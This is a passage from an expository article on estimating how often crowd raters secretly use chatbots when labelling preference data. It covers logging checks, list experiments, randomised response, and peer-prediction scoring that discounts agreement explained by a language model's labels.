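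It also gives match rates by actual use, which the analyst can compare without assuming that raters hide every mode equally often. That is the main advantage over correcting with error rates alone. Whoever reviews the recordings shouldn't see the label or Larkspur's choice. In Farahat's study, job classifications followed pay about three times as closely when the reader could see salaries as when they were hidden, though Farahat calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive.

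A project without its own check could use another project's error rates. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) develops a correction that needs only the two error rates from a small outside sample. The correction requires errors to be nearly unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, and its theory assumes they are rare. It suits the example dataset poorly, because undeclared assisted labels make up 18% of the data and raters may well hide asking an AI for a verdict more often than using it to look something up.

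The check's labels have to be what *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* calls exchangeable with the rest, meaning that both have the same error rates, whatever the source of the check. The rates may differ because crowds differ widely in how much AI use they admit, and because raters who know that software is logging them may work and declare differently.

Raters who refuse logging also create a problem, similar to the one Edwards and colleagues faced when 19 of 244 women declined the HIV test. They gave more weight to tested women who resembled those who declined in age, education and other recorded traits, and the corrected estimate moved only from 2.4% to 2.5%. A labelling project can do the same using raters' experience or speed, but it can't adjust for their honesty because it has no record of it.

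If an analyst replaces declarations with log entries wherever logs exist, recording the source of each entry makes it possible to treat the logged and unlogged parts separately. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) examines the bias from such partly verified columns. If perfect logs covered a random fifth of the labels, the column's overall sensitivity would rise from 40% to 52%, but it would be 100% in the logged part and 40% in the rest.

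### List experiments and randomised response

If a project cannot log tool use, it can use a method that hides each person's answer, such as the list experiment that Nguyen and Goto ran with Vietnamese students. One group counted how many of four harmless statements were true of them, and averaged 1.821. Another group had the same list plus a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and averaged 2.058. The difference of 0.237 implies that 23.7% had cheated, compared with 9.6% who admitted it when asked directly.

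If nobody falsely admitted cheating, the sensitivity of the direct question was 9.6 / 23.7, or about 41%. But even with 924 students, the 23.7% estimate had a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so the true share who cheated could plausibly be from 10% to 37%, and the sensitivity from about 26% to over 90%. The two methods gave almost the same estimate of the share of students who intended to cheat in future, 21.6% and 22.5%.

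Randomised response uses chance to protect each answer. When asked whether a label was AI-assisted, a rater privately flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails. Only a rater who flips heads can answer "no". If half of the flips land heads and 35% of all answers are "no", the unassisted share is 35% / 50%, or 70%, and the assisted share is 30%.

Like a list experiment, this method estimates a rate for the group but can't show whether a particular label was assisted. The question also has to match the rate the analyst wants. "I have used a chatbot on this project" measures the share of raters who ever used one, which can be far higher than the share of assisted labels. Asking each rater about one randomly chosen comparison avoids this problem.

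Bursztyn and colleagues give reasons for caution about both list experiments and randomised response. They found only two list experiments that researchers had checked against the truth for each respondent, and both were less accurate than direct questions. Among the Ugandan firms, about 18% of reports of tax evasion were false with the list method, compared with 5% with direct questions, apparently because the list task confused people. Randomised response gave widely varying results, and in one set of experiments fewer than 23% of participants trusted it to keep them fully anonymous, though most said they understood the instructions. Neither method helps with raters who don't want to admit AI use even to themselves.

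### Comparing raters with one another

Peer prediction doesn't require raters to admit using AI. It scores raters by how well their answers predict other raters' answers. Ordinary peer prediction fails when many raters copy the same chatbot, because their answers agree. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by measuring only the agreement that a language model's answers don't account for.

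The builder has a model label each comparison A or B, then scores raters separately within each group. A rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the same comparison, and loses a point if her answer matches that rater's answer to a different comparison in the same group.

Ines copies Larkspur, so she answers A on every comparison where Larkspur chose A. If the other rater answers A on 65% of these comparisons, Ines agrees with him 65% of the time on both the same comparison and mismatched ones, and scores zero. Ruth judges for herself. If people choose A 90% of the time on half of these comparisons and 40% of the time on the other half, Ruth and the other rater agree 67% of the time on the same comparison but only 54.5% of the time on mismatched ones, so her average score is 0.125. Her score is positive because she notices things that other people notice and Larkspur doesn't.

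The method can catch every kind of cheating only if the labels from the builder's model account for almost all the agreement among copied answers, and between copied answers and the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models and found that it generally failed. Even separate runs of the same model stayed correlated.

If every rater either judges for themselves or submits answers without judging, a weaker assumption is enough to tell the two groups apart. The assumption is that, once the builder accounts for the model's labels, two honest raters agree more closely than a copier agrees with an honest rater or another copier. This generally held when the builder used the same model as the copiers. Without that adjustment, GPT-4's preference labels had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other, so scoring raters on plain agreement would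 have rewarded copying.

The researchers tested detection on 10,461 preference comparisons, each with labels from two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random honest rater scores higher than a random cheater. Their method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best existing methods. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, compared with 0.45 or lower for the best alternative, which is worse than guessing. On three tasks about offensive comments, its average advantage was only 0.01 to 0.02.

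These cheaters were easier to define than real ones, because each followed one strategy throughout, and the test treated all the original raters as honest. Some of those raters scored below the cheaters' average, so a low score doesn't prove copying. The method also isn't designed for raters who form an opinion and then blend it with a chatbot's, and it can penalise the wrong people where language models judge better than humans. For example, if an unaided pharmacist correctly answers that ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril and Larkspur gives the same answer, the pharmacist's answer adds little to her score.

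If the builder doesn't know which chatbot raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several candidate models and keeping the lowest. The result describes a rater rather than an individual label, so a project could use it to choose whose sessions to check more closely. The check could also include some raters with high scores, so that it doesn't cover only those with suspicious scores.

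### Working with a range of error rates

A project without this evidence can still calculate what its declarations would imply under different error rates. Every row below uses a declared share of 13.4%, a visible gap of 10.3 points and a specificity of 0.98.

| Assumed sensitivity | Implied share of assisted labels | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 21 points |
| 0.40 | 30% | 15 points |
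| 0.70 | 17% | 13 points |
| 0.90 | 13% | 12 points |

The gap is at least 12 points in every row, so the conclusion that assisted labels lean towards Larkspur's choice doesn't depend on the exact sensitivity. But the share of assisted labels could be anywhere from an eighth to a half, depending on the sensitivity.

The table still assumes that raters hide every mode equally often. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* compares people's descriptions of themselves with records of what they ate, then repeats the health analysis both with errors unrelated to health and with errors that differ by health outcome. A similar analysis of preference labels would separately vary how often raters declare lookups and verdicts. The true gap could be larger than the table implies if raters hide verdicts more, or smaller if they mostly leave out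 lookups.
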